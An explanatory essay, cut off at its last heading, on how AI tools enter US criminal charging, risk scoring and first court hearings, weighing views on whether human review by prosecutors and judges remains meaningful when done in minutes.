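# AI in criminal charging and first court hearings: can human judges and lawyers still review cases in minutes?

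## From arrest to the first hearing, and where AI enters

In criminal charging, the state formally accuses a person of an offence. In the United States, a prosecutor usually brings the charge, based on a police report. Within hours, days or sometimes weeks, the accused comes before a judge or magistrate for a first hearing, which is often very short. The judge explains the charge and decides whether the person will wait for trial at home or in jail. Lawyers also call this hearing the initial appearance, bond court or, loosely, the arraignment.

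AI has entered this sequence one task at a time. Software drafts some police reports, searches body-camera video and scores defendants for risk. Companies offer prosecutors tools that write first drafts of charges and offer judges tools that do part of a law clerk's work. A person still signs at each step. Prosecutors, judges, defenders and scholars disagree about how much of a safeguard that signature is when the signer has only minutes to review the material.

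### One arrest, step by step

In an invented case, a department store guard stops nineteen-year-old Daniel Pruitt outside the doors with a $60 necktie in his jacket. Daniel tells the police officer who arrives that he was on the phone, forgot about the tie and meant to pay; he has a job interview in the morning. The store's cameras filmed him, and the officer's body camera recorded the conversation. Two years ago he missed a court date over a traffic ticket. The officer arrests him without a warrant and drives him to the county jail, where staff photograph and fingerprint him.

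To make the arrest, the officer needed probable cause, meaning facts that would lead a reasonable person to believe that Daniel had committed an offence. The guard's account and an unpaid tie probably suffice. The officer then writes a report, and almost everyone who handles the case afterwards works from it. The prosecutor has not met Daniel or the guard, and the judge will not meet the guard either. If the officer writes that Daniel "concealed" the tie and leaves out the phone call, that version reaches the prosecutor who decides the charge, and then the judge. The recordings might correct it, but only if somebody watches them.

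The report goes to a prosecutor, who decides whether to prosecute and for which offence. This power, called charging discretion, includes declining to prosecute even where the evidence would support a charge. According to KSL (2026), a Utah news outlet that interviewed two district attorneys about AI, a prosecutor has to ask whether the evidence supports the alleged offence, whether it covers each element of the crime, and whether a prosecution would serve the interests of justice. Daniel's tie comes from one of those interviews, in which Mike Holley, district attorney of Montgomery County, Texas, compared a teenager who steals a tie for a job interview with someone who steals for the thrill. He argued that the offence might be much the same in law but the right outcome very different.

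In more serious cases, which offence to charge can matter more than whether to charge at all. The New Atlantis essay *How to Keep AI From Destroying Prosecution*, co-written by a former trial attorney, describes a real case from Albuquerque in which someone in a car fired shots near a sheriff's deputy. The prosecutor could have charged attempted murder but chose aggravated assault on a peace officer, because New Mexico courts do not infer intent to kill merely from firing a weapon, the dashboard camera had not caught the suspect, and no shot had hit the deputy's car. Neither the complaint nor the indictment included this reasoning, so the next official received her decision without her reasons, and Daniel's judge will be in the same position.

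In some places, no prosecutor reviews the case at this point. In Cook County, Illinois, which includes Chicago, police file all misdemeanours directly with the courts, according to the Gordon Institute at Florida International University. A $60 theft would normally be a misdemeanour. But suppose that in Daniel's county a prosecutor spends a few minutes reading the report and signs a complaint for theft.

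### What a judge must decide, and by when

The prosecutor's signature does not by itself justify keeping Daniel in jail. Florida once treated it as enough. Prosecutors there could charge any noncapital crime by "information", a document that needs neither a grand jury nor a court's permission, and a person jailed on such a charge might wait a month or more before a judge looked at the evidence. Two men arrested in Dade County in March 1971 sued. One was in jail because he could not post a $4,500 bond.

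The U.S. Supreme Court's *Gerstein v. Pugh* (1975) ended that arrangement. All nine justices agreed that the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable seizures, requires a judicial officer to find probable cause before the state can hold a person for an extended period after an arrest without a warrant. The Court reasoned that a prosecutor is too close to law enforcement to make that finding alone. It also noted that detention can deprive a suspect of a job and income and damage family ties.

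Only five of the nine justices joined the next part of the opinion, which makes quick review lawful. The judge need not hear both sides and can rely on written statements and hearsay (second-hand accounts). The accused has no right to a lawyer at this step, because the majority did not regard it as a "critical stage", one at which a defendant is entitled to have counsel present. The majority reasoned that the finding uses the same standard as the arrest, concerns probabilities, and seldom depends on deciding who is telling the truth. They thought cross-examination would add too little in most cases to be worth requiring, and worried that full hearings for every detained person would slow courts that were already overloaded. They also left the decision to prosecute with the prosecutor, so the judge reviews only the grounds for detention.

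For Daniel, this means a judge can read the officer's account and find probable cause without ever learning about the phone call. Knowing about the call might not change the finding, since an unpaid-for tie in a jacket is good reason for suspicion whatever the suspect later says. The probable cause requirement screens out arrests with no real basis, but it doesn't determine who is right.

*Gerstein* required a "prompt" finding but set no deadline. Riverside County, California, held hearings within two days, not counting weekends and holidays, so someone arrested late in the week could wait five days, or seven over Thanksgiving. In *County of Riverside v. McLaughlin* (1991), the U.S. Supreme Court, again by five votes to four, set a presumptive limit of 48 hours. If the finding comes within that limit, the detained person has to prove that any delay was unreasonable, for instance because the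 police spent the time looking for evidence to justify the arrest. After 48 hours, the government must show an emergency or other extraordinary circumstance, and a weekend does not qualify. Justice Scalia, in dissent, would have allowed no more than 24 hours. He objected that the majority was letting an innocent person sit in jail so that the state could conveniently combine the finding with other proceedings.

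Both rulings concern the finding of probable cause, which a judge can make without Daniel present. The hearing at which he appears in person is separate, and Metzger and Hoeffel (2020) argue in *Criminal (Dis)Appearance* that an arrested person has no clearly established constitutional right to a prompt first appearance. Their leading example is Jessica Jauch, whom police in Mississippi arrested in April 2012 on a drug indictment she had never heard of. She first saw a judge after about 90 days. Surveillance video of the supposed sale showed her borrowing $40 from an informant, and the prosecutor moved to dismiss the charges a week after her lawyer watched it. The 48-hour rule would not have helped her, because a grand jury's indictment already counts as a finding of probable cause.

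State deadlines for a first appearance vary. The ABA Journal, citing a research centre that Metzger directs, reports that four states require one within 24 hours and twelve within two to seven days, while more than thirty require only something like "without unnecessary delay". The Bail Project describes waits of more than a week in Oklahoma and says that in many parts of Georgia, one in three people arrested for a misdemeanour stays in jail for three days or longer before seeing a judge. The Bail Project is a charity that campaigns against money bail, but its figures are consistent with the law professors' cases.

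When Daniel reaches the courtroom, the judge should tell him the charge and his right to remain silent, find out whether he qualifies for a public defender, set the next date and decide whether to release or detain him. Bail is the set of terms on which a court releases an accused person until trial. It may be a simple promise to return, supervision, or a sum of money that the defendant loses by failing to appear. To decide, the judge has the police report, the complaint, Daniel's record and, in many courts, a risk assessment score, a statistical estimate of the chance that he will miss court or be arrested again. By now the tie gets almost no attention, and the old missed court date may matter more.

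### Where AI enters

The Blavatnik School of Government's *United States of America* (2026), an entry in Oxford University's AI Justice Atlas, is a useful inventory of these tools, current to March 2026. The account below applies it to Daniel's case and adds the evidence from prosecutors.

| Step | Who acts | AI's place |
|---|---|---|
| Police report | Officer | In use: drafts from body-camera audio |
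| Evidence review | Prosecutor, defence lawyer | In use: transcripts and video search |
| Legal research | Prosecutor, defence lawyer | In use |
| Charge | Prosecutor | Drafting in use in some offices; products on sale to help assess charges |
| Release decision | Judge | In use: risk assessment scores |
| Case memos for the judge | Law clerk or judge | Early stage: "AI clerks" |
| Speaking for the accused | Defence lawyer | Proposed only: AI defence counsel |
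| The ruling itself | Judge | Proposed only: machine rulings |

The first row is important because the police report is the one document that everyone later in the process relies on. A tool such as Axon's Draft One shapes that report by writing a narrative for the officer to edit and approve.

Video search is the least controversial use of AI at this stage. Sim Gill, district attorney of Salt Lake County, told KSL that when five officers wearing cameras spend 45 minutes at a call, the prosecutor receives nearly four hours of footage. Software transcribes it and flags the moments likely to be relevant, which Gill then watches himself. Public defenders in Kentucky reported that a similar tool, JusticeText, saved them hours per case, although there was not enough money to give it to all of them. In Daniel's case, a prosecutor with a stack of other files could search the transcript for "phone"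 or "pay" and within seconds find his explanation, which they might otherwise never hear.

AI's role in charging is harder to establish. A charging recommendation is an output that proposes whether to prosecute and for which offences, and a prosecutor can accept, change or reject it. Gill said that his office would not delegate charging decisions to AI, and Holley rejected the idea of software deciding on dismissals, plea offers or diversion. Other prosecutors seem to have gone further, at least with the paperwork. The New Atlantis essay describes a growing use of consumer chatbots for charging documents, and according to *Hiding in Plain Sight*, a study of AI-written legal memos, some offices report using AI to draft such documents. Thomson Reuters advertises CoCounsel to prosecutors as a way to summarise police reports "to assess case strength and approve charges". The advertisement shows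 only that the product is for sale, and none of these sources counts the offices that have bought or used such a tool. Having software type up a charge that a prosecutor has already chosen is also different from asking it which charge to choose, though a prosecutor could easily slip from the first to the second late in the day.

Risk assessment scores go directly to the judge. The Blavatnik School of Government finds that some form of them is used in pretrial decisions in all fifty states, though the instrument varies from place to place. The scores come from statistical models, a different technology from the chatbots, and the judge is formally free to decide against them.

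AI clerks are newer. The company Learned Hand offers judges a tool that summarises the parties' briefs, links to the cited sources and flags places where counsel has misstated the facts. A first hearing in a shoplifting case seldom involves briefs, so such a tool would have to change a lot before it affected Daniel. Some courts have already limited the use of AI. In October 2024, Delaware's Supreme Court issued an interim policy that allowed judges and staff limited use of generative AI but forbade them to delegate decisions to it.

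The last two rows of the table describe ideas, not known uses. The Oxford inventory lists no court or defence use in which AI decides a first hearing or a court assigns an AI system as a defendant's only lawyer. Its compilers did not check every jurisdiction, so they could have missed a local experiment. For now, AI judges appear in films such as *Mercy*, a 2026 thriller in which an AI rules on guilt. Kanasky and Wood (2026), in *What Trial Teams Should Know About AI Jury Research Tools*, concede that the premise may seem unrealistic but see hints that the law could move that way.

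### Two meanings of a hearing "in minutes"

People who worry about justice "in minutes" may mean hearings that last only minutes. Such hearings are well documented in American courts and predate generative AI.

Automatic scheduling and drafting could also let a court call a hearing within minutes of the charge. In *Riverside*, the U.S. Supreme Court listed the work that officials do in the hours after an arrest, which includes reviewing records, drafting charging documents, arranging for counsel to appear and working out the appropriate bail. Software could shorten at least the first two. An article on Practice Source describes a hypothetical prosecutor's office where an AI system goes through the night's arrests and has charging recommendations and draft bills ready by morning. Such a system could easily be extended to book the courtroom too. Software could less easily shorten other delays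 on the Court's list, such as moving prisoners between buildings or finding a magistrate at night.

This second kind of speed could help defendants. If a judge sees Daniel the same evening and releases him, he gets to his interview. Several states already have a judge decide on probable cause as soon as booking is complete, and the Court praised them for it. But a defender who meets Daniel at 7:00 for a 7:10 hearing has no time to get the store's video or call the aunt who would vouch for him. The law offers little protection here. *Riverside* limits how late the probable cause finding may come, but neither ruling sets a minimum time for preparing or deciding. A court could hold a five-minute hearing ten minutes after the charge and still satisfy the 48-hour rule.

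### What counts as human review

Most official answers to these worries rely on keeping a human in the loop, meaning that a person must approve each decision before it takes effect. Examples include Draft One's requirement that an officer approve the narrative and a prosecutor's signature on a charge that software proposed.

Review is meaningful only if the reviewer has the authority, information, time and willingness to reach a different result. Daniel's judge has the authority, but whether the judge has the rest depends on the court. Even a willing judge may lack information. ABC15's *MCAO warns law enforcement about AI use in police narratives* describes a drink-driving case in which an Arizona court commissioner was "unable to meaningfully weigh" an arrest narrative because he could not tell how much of it AI had written.

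A reviewer's willingness to check a machine's work can also fade unnoticed. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice even when available information contradicts it. In Police1's *AI can write the police report. But who defends it in court?* (2026), Eric Atstupenas, a lawyer for the Massachusetts police chiefs' association, describes how it might develop. An officer checks the first few AI drafts line by line against notes and recordings. After dozens of drafts that seem accurate, the officer reads less closely and eventually signs one that contains an invented fact. Atstupenas offers this as a warning, without measurements to support it, but the same thing could happen to a prosecutor reviewing a queue of proposed charges or a judge reading a column of risk scores.

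People hold three competing views on what to do about this. Some think AI should prepare cases, and perhaps decide the routine ones, so that lawyers and judges can spend their time where it is needed. Others think humans must do the charging, judging and defending, however accurate the software becomes. A third group thinks a human signature does not protect the accused, because the person who signs may be unable or unwilling to disagree.

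## The first view: AI should prepare cases, and perhaps decide routine ones

People who favour AI in the criminal courts usually start from the fact that those courts are overstretched. Prosecutors sign charges on files they have had no time to read in full, and judges rule on papers they can only skim. Supporters argue that if software did the sorting, lawyers and judges would get back some of the time they need to exercise judgment. An elected prosecutor in west Texas writes in National Law Review's *Prosecutors Urgently Need AI Expertise, Guidance, and Tools* (2026) that AI "can be the difference between success and failure" for an overextended office. Alan Albright, a federal trial judge in Texas, argues similarly in *Judges On AI* that handing over administrative work gives judges more time for the issues that the parties actually contest. According to a column in the Daily Journal,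 a California legal newspaper, every trial judge in America has to choose between doing the job well and doing it at all.

Almost everyone who holds this view wants a person to make the final decision. A few would let a machine decide some disputes, but not those in which someone could be jailed.

### Two district attorneys' offices

The lawyers in Sim Gill's office in Salt Lake County use AI for legal research and to search body-camera video. They work in closed systems, which keep case information out of public chatbots, and Gill expects them to read every source the software finds. He told KSL that the office does not use AI to write court motions or make substantive legal decisions. He has also told the police that an officer who drafts a report with AI should disclose that and check the contents, because the officer is the one who will testify.

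Mike Holley's office in Montgomery County, Texas, has gone further. Before the sentencing of a man convicted of sexually abusing children, prosecutors asked an AI tool to search a huge file of his Snapchat messages for every exchange with someone who identified as a child. Holley said the search would have taken people hours, maybe days. Prosecutors checked the output against the original records before showing the results to the judge. The office also uses AI to compare draft warrant applications with the police reports and catch errors such as two swapped digits in an IP address, which could lead police to the wrong household.

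*An AI primer for prosecutors on its peril and potential*, an earlier article that Holley (2024) wrote when he was the office's second-in-command, gives a longer list. It describes using AI to summarise arrest reports and jail calls, and to pick out interview statements that incriminate or help to clear the suspect. The office had also used AI to draft charge language in cases about promoting child pornography, though nothing in that description suggests that software chose the offence. But Holley also thought AI could help with bond recommendations and estimate a defendant's chances of succeeding on probation or in diversion, a programme that lets someone avoid prosecution by meeting conditions.

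Those uses are compatible with his later refusal to let software decide such matters, but software can influence a decision without making it. If a prosecutor has ninety seconds for a file and the software gives the defendant a 20 percent chance of completing diversion, the prosecutor will treat that number as a recommendation, whatever the office calls it. A system built in Shanghai is openly designed to recommend charges.

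For now, the line depends mostly on the people drawing it. The National Best Practices Committee's *Integrating AI* (2025), guidance from a group of prosecutors in thirty states, offers a model policy that forbids staff to rely on AI in forming legal conclusions and holds them responsible for any decision based on its output. It also reprints Montgomery County's policy, which covers approved software and confidential data but has no rule about charging or dismissal. A later district attorney could therefore move Holley's line without breaking that policy. Holley told KSL, "If I could un-invent AI, I would." Gill worries that lawyers who lean on it will become "cognitively lazy".

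As a safeguard, both men rely on a lawyer to check whatever the software flags. The lawyer can catch false hits but not what the software passed over, because nobody looks there. *An AI Playground for the Courts* (Ho and Martin, 2026) describes this problem in a test where an AI agent analysed public comments on a federal environmental rule. The agent found a docket of 88,800 comments, worked through about 1,200 pages of them and produced a well-cited memo in 18 minutes. The researchers discovered only by inspecting its steps that it had retrieved just the top ten results of each search. Someone who saw only the memo could not have known which objections were missing. In a charging office, the missing passage might be Daniel Pruitt telling the officer that he forgot about the tie.

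### An AI clerk for judges

Judges have begun to use AI too. Minnesota Lawyer (2026) reports that in a Northwestern University survey of 112 federal judges, more than 60 percent had used an AI tool at least once in their judicial work and about 22 percent used one daily or weekly. But about a fifth of those surveyed formally prohibit AI in their chambers, according to Ho and Martin.

Learned Hand makes its AI clerk only for courts. Its founder, Shlomo Klapper, a former federal appeals court clerk, calls the product a "reasoning engine" for judges (LawNext, 2026). A judge or staff member uploads the case papers, and the software organises them by type of motion. It then researches the law, analyses the arguments and drafts a memo or an order, and it can match a judge's style from writing samples. Learned Hand (2025) describes the legal material as a "closed universe" of verified authorities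 and guidance from the court. A last step, called Deep Verify, checks each sentence of a draft order against its citations. The software uses language models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Law360 Pulse's *Legal AI Co. Clio Acquires Judiciary-Focused Learned Hand* reports that the legal technology company Clio has bought the firm.

Learned Hand tests its tool for accuracy and bias but had published no results when CalMatters' *California judges are testing a new AI clerk* (2026) appeared in May, leaving outsiders no figures to judge it by. Ho co-wrote an evaluation of other leading legal research products, whose makers had also promised that looking up real sources would end invented citations. Those products still gave false information between 17 and 33 percent of the time, though Learned Hand may do better.

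Los Angeles County runs the largest trial court in the United States, and its pilot is the most closely watched. Half a dozen civil judges have access to the tool under a contract worth about $314,000 that runs into early 2027. The court's chief executive, David Slayton, says they and their research attorneys use it to do research, summarise motions and help draft tentative rulings, the provisional decisions that California judges often issue before hearing argument. The contract permits testing on live cases, but the court has been less clear about whether judges use the tool on them. A spokesperson told CalMatters that testing covers only motions that judges have already decided. But the court also told the Los Angeles Times (*AI pilot program in L.A. County courts will help judges craft rulings*) that judges must review and edit a draft "before adopting tentative rulings", which suggests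 use on live cases.

It also includes a plan to test the tool in the criminal division, where the court does not yet use it. The contract lists two kinds of criminal motion. In a motion to suppress, a defendant asks the judge to keep evidence out of a trial, often because the police obtained it illegally. In a motion for postconviction relief, someone already convicted asks the court to reopen the case. At a lunch in March, two judges who lead the criminal branch told colleagues that the tool could one day help with petitions under California's Racial Justice Act, which lets people challenge convictions and sentences affected by racial bias. One judge who was there recalled them saying it could generate tentative decisions on whether a petition should go forward. Klapper and Slayton deny any such plan, though a spokesperson confirmed the contract would allow it. Slayton says the court will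 not extend the tool until it has proved effective, but he has not said what kind of evaluation would show that.

Riverside County has a smaller, $10,000 pilot in which seven civil and probate attorneys use the tool mainly for research memos. It does not draft tentative rulings there. When Klapper asked which tasks caused the most difficulty, the court suggested that any criminal work focus on "things with the largest paper records", such as challenges to death sentences and hearings on revoking parole.

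Since the summer of 2025, the Michigan Supreme Court has used Learned Hand to review applications for permission to appeal in both civil and criminal cases. Before signing the contract, staff compared the tool's output with the court's own work from past cases. This was a sensible test, and its results would be worth publishing. A contributor to a working-group report from Michigan Courts (2024) hoped that generative AI would assist judges, lawyers and court staff without replacing them.

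These pilots show that an AI clerk is most tempting for the longest files, where it saves the most time. In criminal law, those files often belong to people facing the longest sentences. At a first hearing the file is short, and a better summary of the officer's report would still leave out Daniel's phone call. Gill's kind of video search would help Daniel's judge more than Learned Hand would, provided somebody ran it before the hearing.

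### Does a draft ruling sway the judge?

Nathan Hochman, the district attorney of Los Angeles County, told the Los Angeles Times that AI could save judges time on repetitive civil motions that cite the same precedents, but he objects to letting it draft rulings. Even when a human clerk proposes an outcome before the judge has taken a position, he said, the proposal "greatly influences what the judge's position should be". A Los Angeles judge who is outside the pilot and spoke anonymously agreed that a draft becomes the judge's reference point even if the judge doesn't adopt it. Hochman worries most about criminal cases, where a mistake could send the wrong person to prison or let a guilty one go.

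The court's chief spokesman, Rob Oftring, replied that judges have long had this kind of help from research attorneys and law clerks, who summarise cases, research the law and help with drafts. He said their work "does not supplant the judicial officer's independent role in decision-making". Presiding Judge Sergio Tapia promised in Learned Hand's announcement of the partnership that the tool would not replace or compromise the independence of judges.

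This reply is fair but incomplete. Hochman's own example is a human clerk, so his objection applies equally to a practice that courts have accepted for generations. But a judge can ask a clerk why she favored one outcome, and over a year will learn where her judgment is weak. Different judges also have different clerks. If the nearly 600 judicial officers in Los Angeles all came to use one product, any slant in its drafts would push them all in the same direction.

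Requiring judges to review and edit a draft doesn't answer the objection either, because they edit it after reading it. Riverside's practice of asking for a research memo without a proposed ruling comes closer to answering it, although what comes first in a memo can still influence the reader. Studies of judges who receive risk scores are better evidence of how far judges follow a machine than anyone's memories of clerks.

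### What the accused might gain

A better argument for AI preparation than convenience is that overloaded offices harm defendants too. The state may already have the evidence that clears someone, as it did with the video that ended the case against Jessica Jauch. Holley's office has used a tool to pick out the helpful statements in an interview, and such a tool could find that kind of evidence on the first day.

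Whether it does so depends on what the user searches for. In the Snapchat case, prosecutors searched for further evidence against a man already found guilty, as one would expect at sentencing. An office that runs only such searches will build stronger cases faster but do nothing for people like Jauch. To get the benefit supporters promise, prosecutors would have to routinely search for evidence of innocence before they charge. Defence lawyers with similar tools could run that search themselves if they got the recordings in time.

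Supporters of this view also argue that AI could reduce delays. For someone in jail, a backlog at the prosecutor's office means more nights there and perhaps a lost job. Holley says that when an office can't fill its posts, "that's not fair to anybody", because cases take longer for both victims and defendants. This is plausible, but he and Gill describe savings in lawyers' hours, and neither gives a figure for days in jail. An office that saves an hour on one case can use it to review the next one more closely or to charge five more people. Klapper expects the volume of work to keep growing, partly because chatbots help people without lawyers to file cases. If he is right, courts will use some of the time AI saves them to handle these extra filings.

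Supporters also point out that human decisions vary. In the Albuquerque shooting, a different prosecutor might have charged attempted murder, and the accused has no say in who handles the case. Ho and Martin describe a comparison in which contract law professors graded answers to common hypotheticals without knowing who or what had written them. The professors preferred the AI answers to those of their peers about 75 percent of the time. They rated 3.5 percent of the AI answers harmful, compared with nearly 40 percent of one professor's answers. Answering contract hypotheticals is very different from reviewing a police report with a missing phone call, but the result undercuts the assumption that a human expert is always the safer choice.

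Klapper builds on this point by arguing that his software has an advantage over people because it can be tested for bias. "I'm saying we can test it," he told CalMatters, without claiming that it is free of bias. This is probably the best argument for this view. A court could run the same file through the software a thousand times, changing only the defendant's name or race, and count how often the answer changed, which nobody can do with a judge. But the argument only works once somebody has run the tests and let others see the results. Software is also not inherently consistent. Holley warns that the same prompt can produce a slightly different answer the second time, and cites a Washington State judge who in 2024 refused to admit AI-enhanced video partly because nobody could reproduce the results.

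A California law meant to counter human bias gives software a much smaller role. Since January 2025, section 741 of the state's Penal Code has required prosecutors to begin with a race-blind evaluation, with exceptions for some kinds of crime. Staff or software first remove the suspect's race, and details that would reveal it, from the police report. A prosecutor who has not seen those details then decides only whether the case deserves a charge. In a second review, a prosecutor reads the full file and chooses the offences. If that review reverses the first decision, the office must record and explain the change.

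Software used in this way only removes information, so Hochman's worry about a ready-made answer doesn't apply. An office can also audit the written explanation. But redaction can't correct an officer's choice of whom to stop or what to leave out of the report. It is also hard to combine with Gill's main use of AI, because body-camera video usually shows the suspect's race, so a prosecutor doing the blind evaluation can't watch it. A redacted transcript might solve this problem.

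### From preparing cases to deciding them

A bolder version of this view would let a machine decide routine matters at once and have a human hear any appeal. The most prominent advocate of a similar approach is Bridget McCormack, a former chief justice of Michigan who now heads the American Arbitration Association. Arbitration is a private alternative to court in which the parties agree to accept an outsider's decision. Her argument, which The Verge's *All rise for JudgeGPT* (2026) reported and techyes' *Ai judges arbitration* (2026) reproduces, is about small and medium businesses. She says most can't afford any legal help, and a single dispute can put them out of business. AI could give them an affordable way to settle disputes that they could manage on their own. Without it, such a business may realistically get no hearing at all, so even an imperfect machine could be an improvement. McCormack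 and the other optimists see a lasting role for human decision-makers.

No judge, prosecutor or scholar of similar standing appears to have defended machine decisions about detention before trial. Gill and Holley reject machine decisions in their own offices. Slayton says generative AI "will not make judicial decisions" in Los Angeles, and Klapper, who would have the most to sell, says no technology company should be making consequential decisions for the public. American law is also an obstacle, because *Gerstein* requires a judicial officer to find probable cause. The scholarly debate is more about which tasks to hand over. One paper, whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Smith, Howard & Edezhath on Charting the Gulf Between Artificial Intelligence and Judging* (2026), proposes a way to identify the parts of a court's work where high-performing models could operate without violating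 due process.

Still, the bolder proposal, that AI should decide routine cases, deserves a test, because officials are hurried and their decisions do vary. But a machine should decide only if it does better than they do on the same cases with the same information, and in charging there is often no agreed answer to score it against. Holley's two tie thieves, for example, may have committed the same offence and still deserve different treatment. A machine that ruled on Daniel's case from the officer's report would also lack whatever the officer left out, and would only reach a decision faster.

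The comparison with arbitration fails because Daniel hasn't agreed to let a machine decide his case, and time spent in detention can't be given back. Businesses can agree to an AI arbitrator, and if it gets the sum wrong, the winner can pay the money back. If a machine detains Daniel on Monday night and a judge reverses the decision on Thursday, he will already have lost three days and missed his job interview.

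A right of appeal to a human protects people less than it seems to at this stage. A nineteen-year-old in a cell without a lawyer may not know that he can appeal or what to say. If few people appeal, most of the AI's rulings will stand without human review. Many appeals would keep judges as busy as before, and they would start each case with a ruling already in front of them, which is what Hochman objected to. Someone also has to decide which cases are routine, and Daniel's looks routine largely because the report leaves out his side.

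The argument for letting AI decide routine cases is stronger for release than for detention. If software could order release but not detention, a judge would still make every decision to jail someone, and some people would get home sooner. But the software's mistakes could harm the public, and Hochman's fear of wrongly letting someone go would still apply. Also, if AI preparation frees as much of judges' time as its supporters expect, judges will have time to decide the routine cases themselves, which weakens the argument even for release.

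## The second view: charging, judging and defending must stay human

Some judges and lawyers think Daniel Pruitt has a right to have a person decide on his release, even if a machine could decide more accurately than a tired judge. Others say the same about the choice of charge, or about the lawyer who speaks for him. Because they claim a right, their argument doesn't depend on how good the software becomes.

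### The right to a human judge and a human lawyer

Margaret Satterthwaite, the UN Special Rapporteur on the independence of judges and lawyers, makes this claim most fully in *Artificial intelligence in judicial systems* (2025). She starts from the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which gives everyone the right to a hearing before a "competent, independent and impartial tribunal" and to the help of a lawyer of their own choosing. The treaty's drafters had no reason to specify that the tribunal or the lawyer should be human, but Satterthwaite reads both rights as requiring it. The UN committee that interprets the treaty allows no exceptions to the right to such a tribunal, so if her reading is correct, no backlog could justify replacing judges with software.

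Some of her reasons come from judges she consulted. Several told her that certain cases, such as family disputes, need human understanding. Others said AI can't reason and therefore can't give a reasoned decision, or that only a human finding of guilt respects a defendant's dignity. Better models could disprove the claim that AI can't reason, but the point about dignity doesn't depend on how good the models are.

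Satterthwaite also worries about who controls the AI. A government that wants to influence a thousand judges has to pressure each of them, but it could influence a single AI system by changing how its makers train it. She reports that Chinese courts already use AI tools to monitor and evaluate judges' decisions, which rewards judges for conforming to the software. Private suppliers could gain similar influence, and trade secrecy might prevent courts from noticing.

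Her main concern about lawyers is that states will replace free legal aid with cheaper AI programs, so that only people who can pay will have a human lawyer. But she supports AI as a tool for human lawyers, and cites a field study in which 90 percent of legal aid professionals with free access to AI products said they got more done.

Her recommendations are not binding on any government. One of them, that predictive analytics should "never be used as a basis for prosecution or detention", would disrupt American practice, because many American courts use risk assessment scores when they decide on release. She is more open to software that helps people get out of jail. In Nigeria, Citizens' Gavel is testing a tool that reads a scanned case file and gives prosecutors a quick legal opinion on whether the suspect could be released before trial. The organisation hopes to cut the time between arrest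 and release from months to days.

### Where others draw the line

The Justice Studies Center of the Americas, a research centre in Santiago, applies a similar principle to prosecutors. Pizarro Zúñiga (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Public Prosecution*, writes for the centre that AI may never fully automate or replace decisions that the law assigns to prosecutors, including charging, negotiating alternatives to trial and asking a court for precautionary measures such as detention. But he classes software that supports a charging decision as "high risk" and would allow it under strict controls. Under these principles, a prosecutor in Daniel's county could receive a charging recommendation, provided that she reviewed it critically and was free to reject it.

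D.Y. Chandrachud, a former Chief Justice of India, is stricter about scores. In a speech in November 2026, which Jha, in *Bail can't be based on probability scores*, reported, he set five tests for any AI tool in a courtroom:

- Humans keep control of judicial decisions.
- Courts don't use AI probability scores in matters of personal liberty.
- Courts tell litigants when they use AI in their case.
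- The technology reaches people without digital access.
- Secure systems and sovereign databases protect sensitive court data.

He said that a tool that fails even one of the tests does not belong in court. A risk score for Daniel would fail the second test even if a judge made the final decision, at least if the statistical formula behind the score counts as AI.

The case for this rule is reasonable. A score of 30 percent means roughly thirty in a hundred people with similar records missed court. The judge can't learn from the score why Daniel missed his date two years ago, but Daniel can explain if the judge asks. Perhaps the notice went to an old address. But a judge who guesses at Daniel's reliability is also making a prediction, and banning the score doesn't ensure the judge will ask him anything.

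### Vos and the problem of consent

Sir Geoffrey Vos, the outgoing head of civil justice in England and Wales, expects machines to decide many routine disputes and welcomes much of this. He also wants to protect a right to a human decision, but has changed his account of how to do so.

Vos (2024), in *Are rights sufficiently human in the age of the machine?*, described a spectrum of decisions, from calculating pensions to taking a child from its parents or sentencing someone who pleads emotional mitigation. He tentatively suggested a right to "material human consideration" of decisions that call for empathy. He thought a consent requirement would be useless, because organisations would collect consent as routinely as websites do for cookies.

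By 2026 Vos had made consent central to his argument. In a lecture to Scottish judges, *Artificial Intelligence and the Judiciary*, Vos (2026) argued that people should give up a human judicial decision only with fully informed consent, and only after legislation that follows a careful debate. That August, in the *John Lehane Memorial Lecture*, Vos (2026) repeated the demand for consent and described human decisions in both criminal and civil cases as "deeply entrenched in our constitutional settlement". He was thinking of people who might happily let a machine assess their injury damages in minutes instead of waiting years for a judge.

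His earlier objection about cookies applies even more strongly in a jail. Suppose staff offer Daniel a machine's ruling tonight or a judge's on Thursday. He picks the machine because his interview is in the morning. He understands the choice, but the state holding him would make him spend three nights in a cell to get a judge's ruling. His consent would be meaningful only if he could see a judge just as soon.

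In *Keynote speech by the Master of the Rolls*, Vos (2025) says judges need this protection more than other officials do because their decisions are "the end of the road". Someone who disagrees with a government department can go to court, but has nowhere else to go after the courts. This reason is weaker for a first hearing because another judge can usually revisit a detention order, although a later reversal won't give Daniel back the interview.

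### Why the Albuquerque prosecutor chose assault

The most detailed argument about charging is in The New Atlantis essay on the Albuquerque shooting. To win a conviction for attempted first-degree murder, the prosecutor would have had to prove that the suspect willfully and deliberately intended to kill the deputy and took a substantial step towards doing it.

She compared the evidence with each element of that offence and then considered what the defence would say. It could argue that the shots were warnings fired in frustration, since someone trying to kill from close range would probably have hit the car. It could also argue that the sounds on the recording might have been fireworks or an engine backfiring. A grand jury could have refused to indict, or a trial jury could have acquitted, and nobody would have been punished for the shooting. Aggravated assault on a peace officer required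 no proof of intent to kill and carried a comparable sentence. She signed that charge, and the suspect was convicted.

The essay suggests giving two chatbots an early news report of the shooting and asking each for a charging memo. According to the essay, one may recommend attempted murder and the other aggravated assault, and both will probably invent evidence, such as body-camera footage. This comparison is unfair because the prosecutor had the real file, while the news report wrongly said that bullets had hit the deputy's car several times. A fair comparison would give the chatbots the prosecutor's file.

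Their main argument doesn't depend on such mistakes. A charge uses the power of the state against someone, and the prosecutor who signs it becomes responsible for defending it against motions, before a jury and on appeal. If she was wrong, others can examine her reasoning and correct it. A chatbot's memo has no named official behind it and no record of which rules produced the answer. A more accurate chatbot would still lack both, and the writers think greater accuracy could make things worse, because people would more easily mistake a fluent memo for a decision that a person had made. They also worry that the software would take over the work through which junior prosecutors learn to judge cases.

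The charging documents left out the prosecutor's reasons, which weakens this argument because the human decision had no public audit trail either. A supervisor could still have asked her to explain it.

The writers would also let prosecutors use AI under four conditions. Officials must approve the legal definitions and rules it applies, the same facts must always produce the same result, prosecutors must be able to reconstruct how it reached that result, and the office must revise the rules when cases show they are flawed. Such a system would have much of what they say chatbots lack, and it would be more consistent than any group of human prosecutors. Even then, the writers would only let it flag departures from office policy, and a prosecutor would still decide.

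### Would the case survive an accurate machine?

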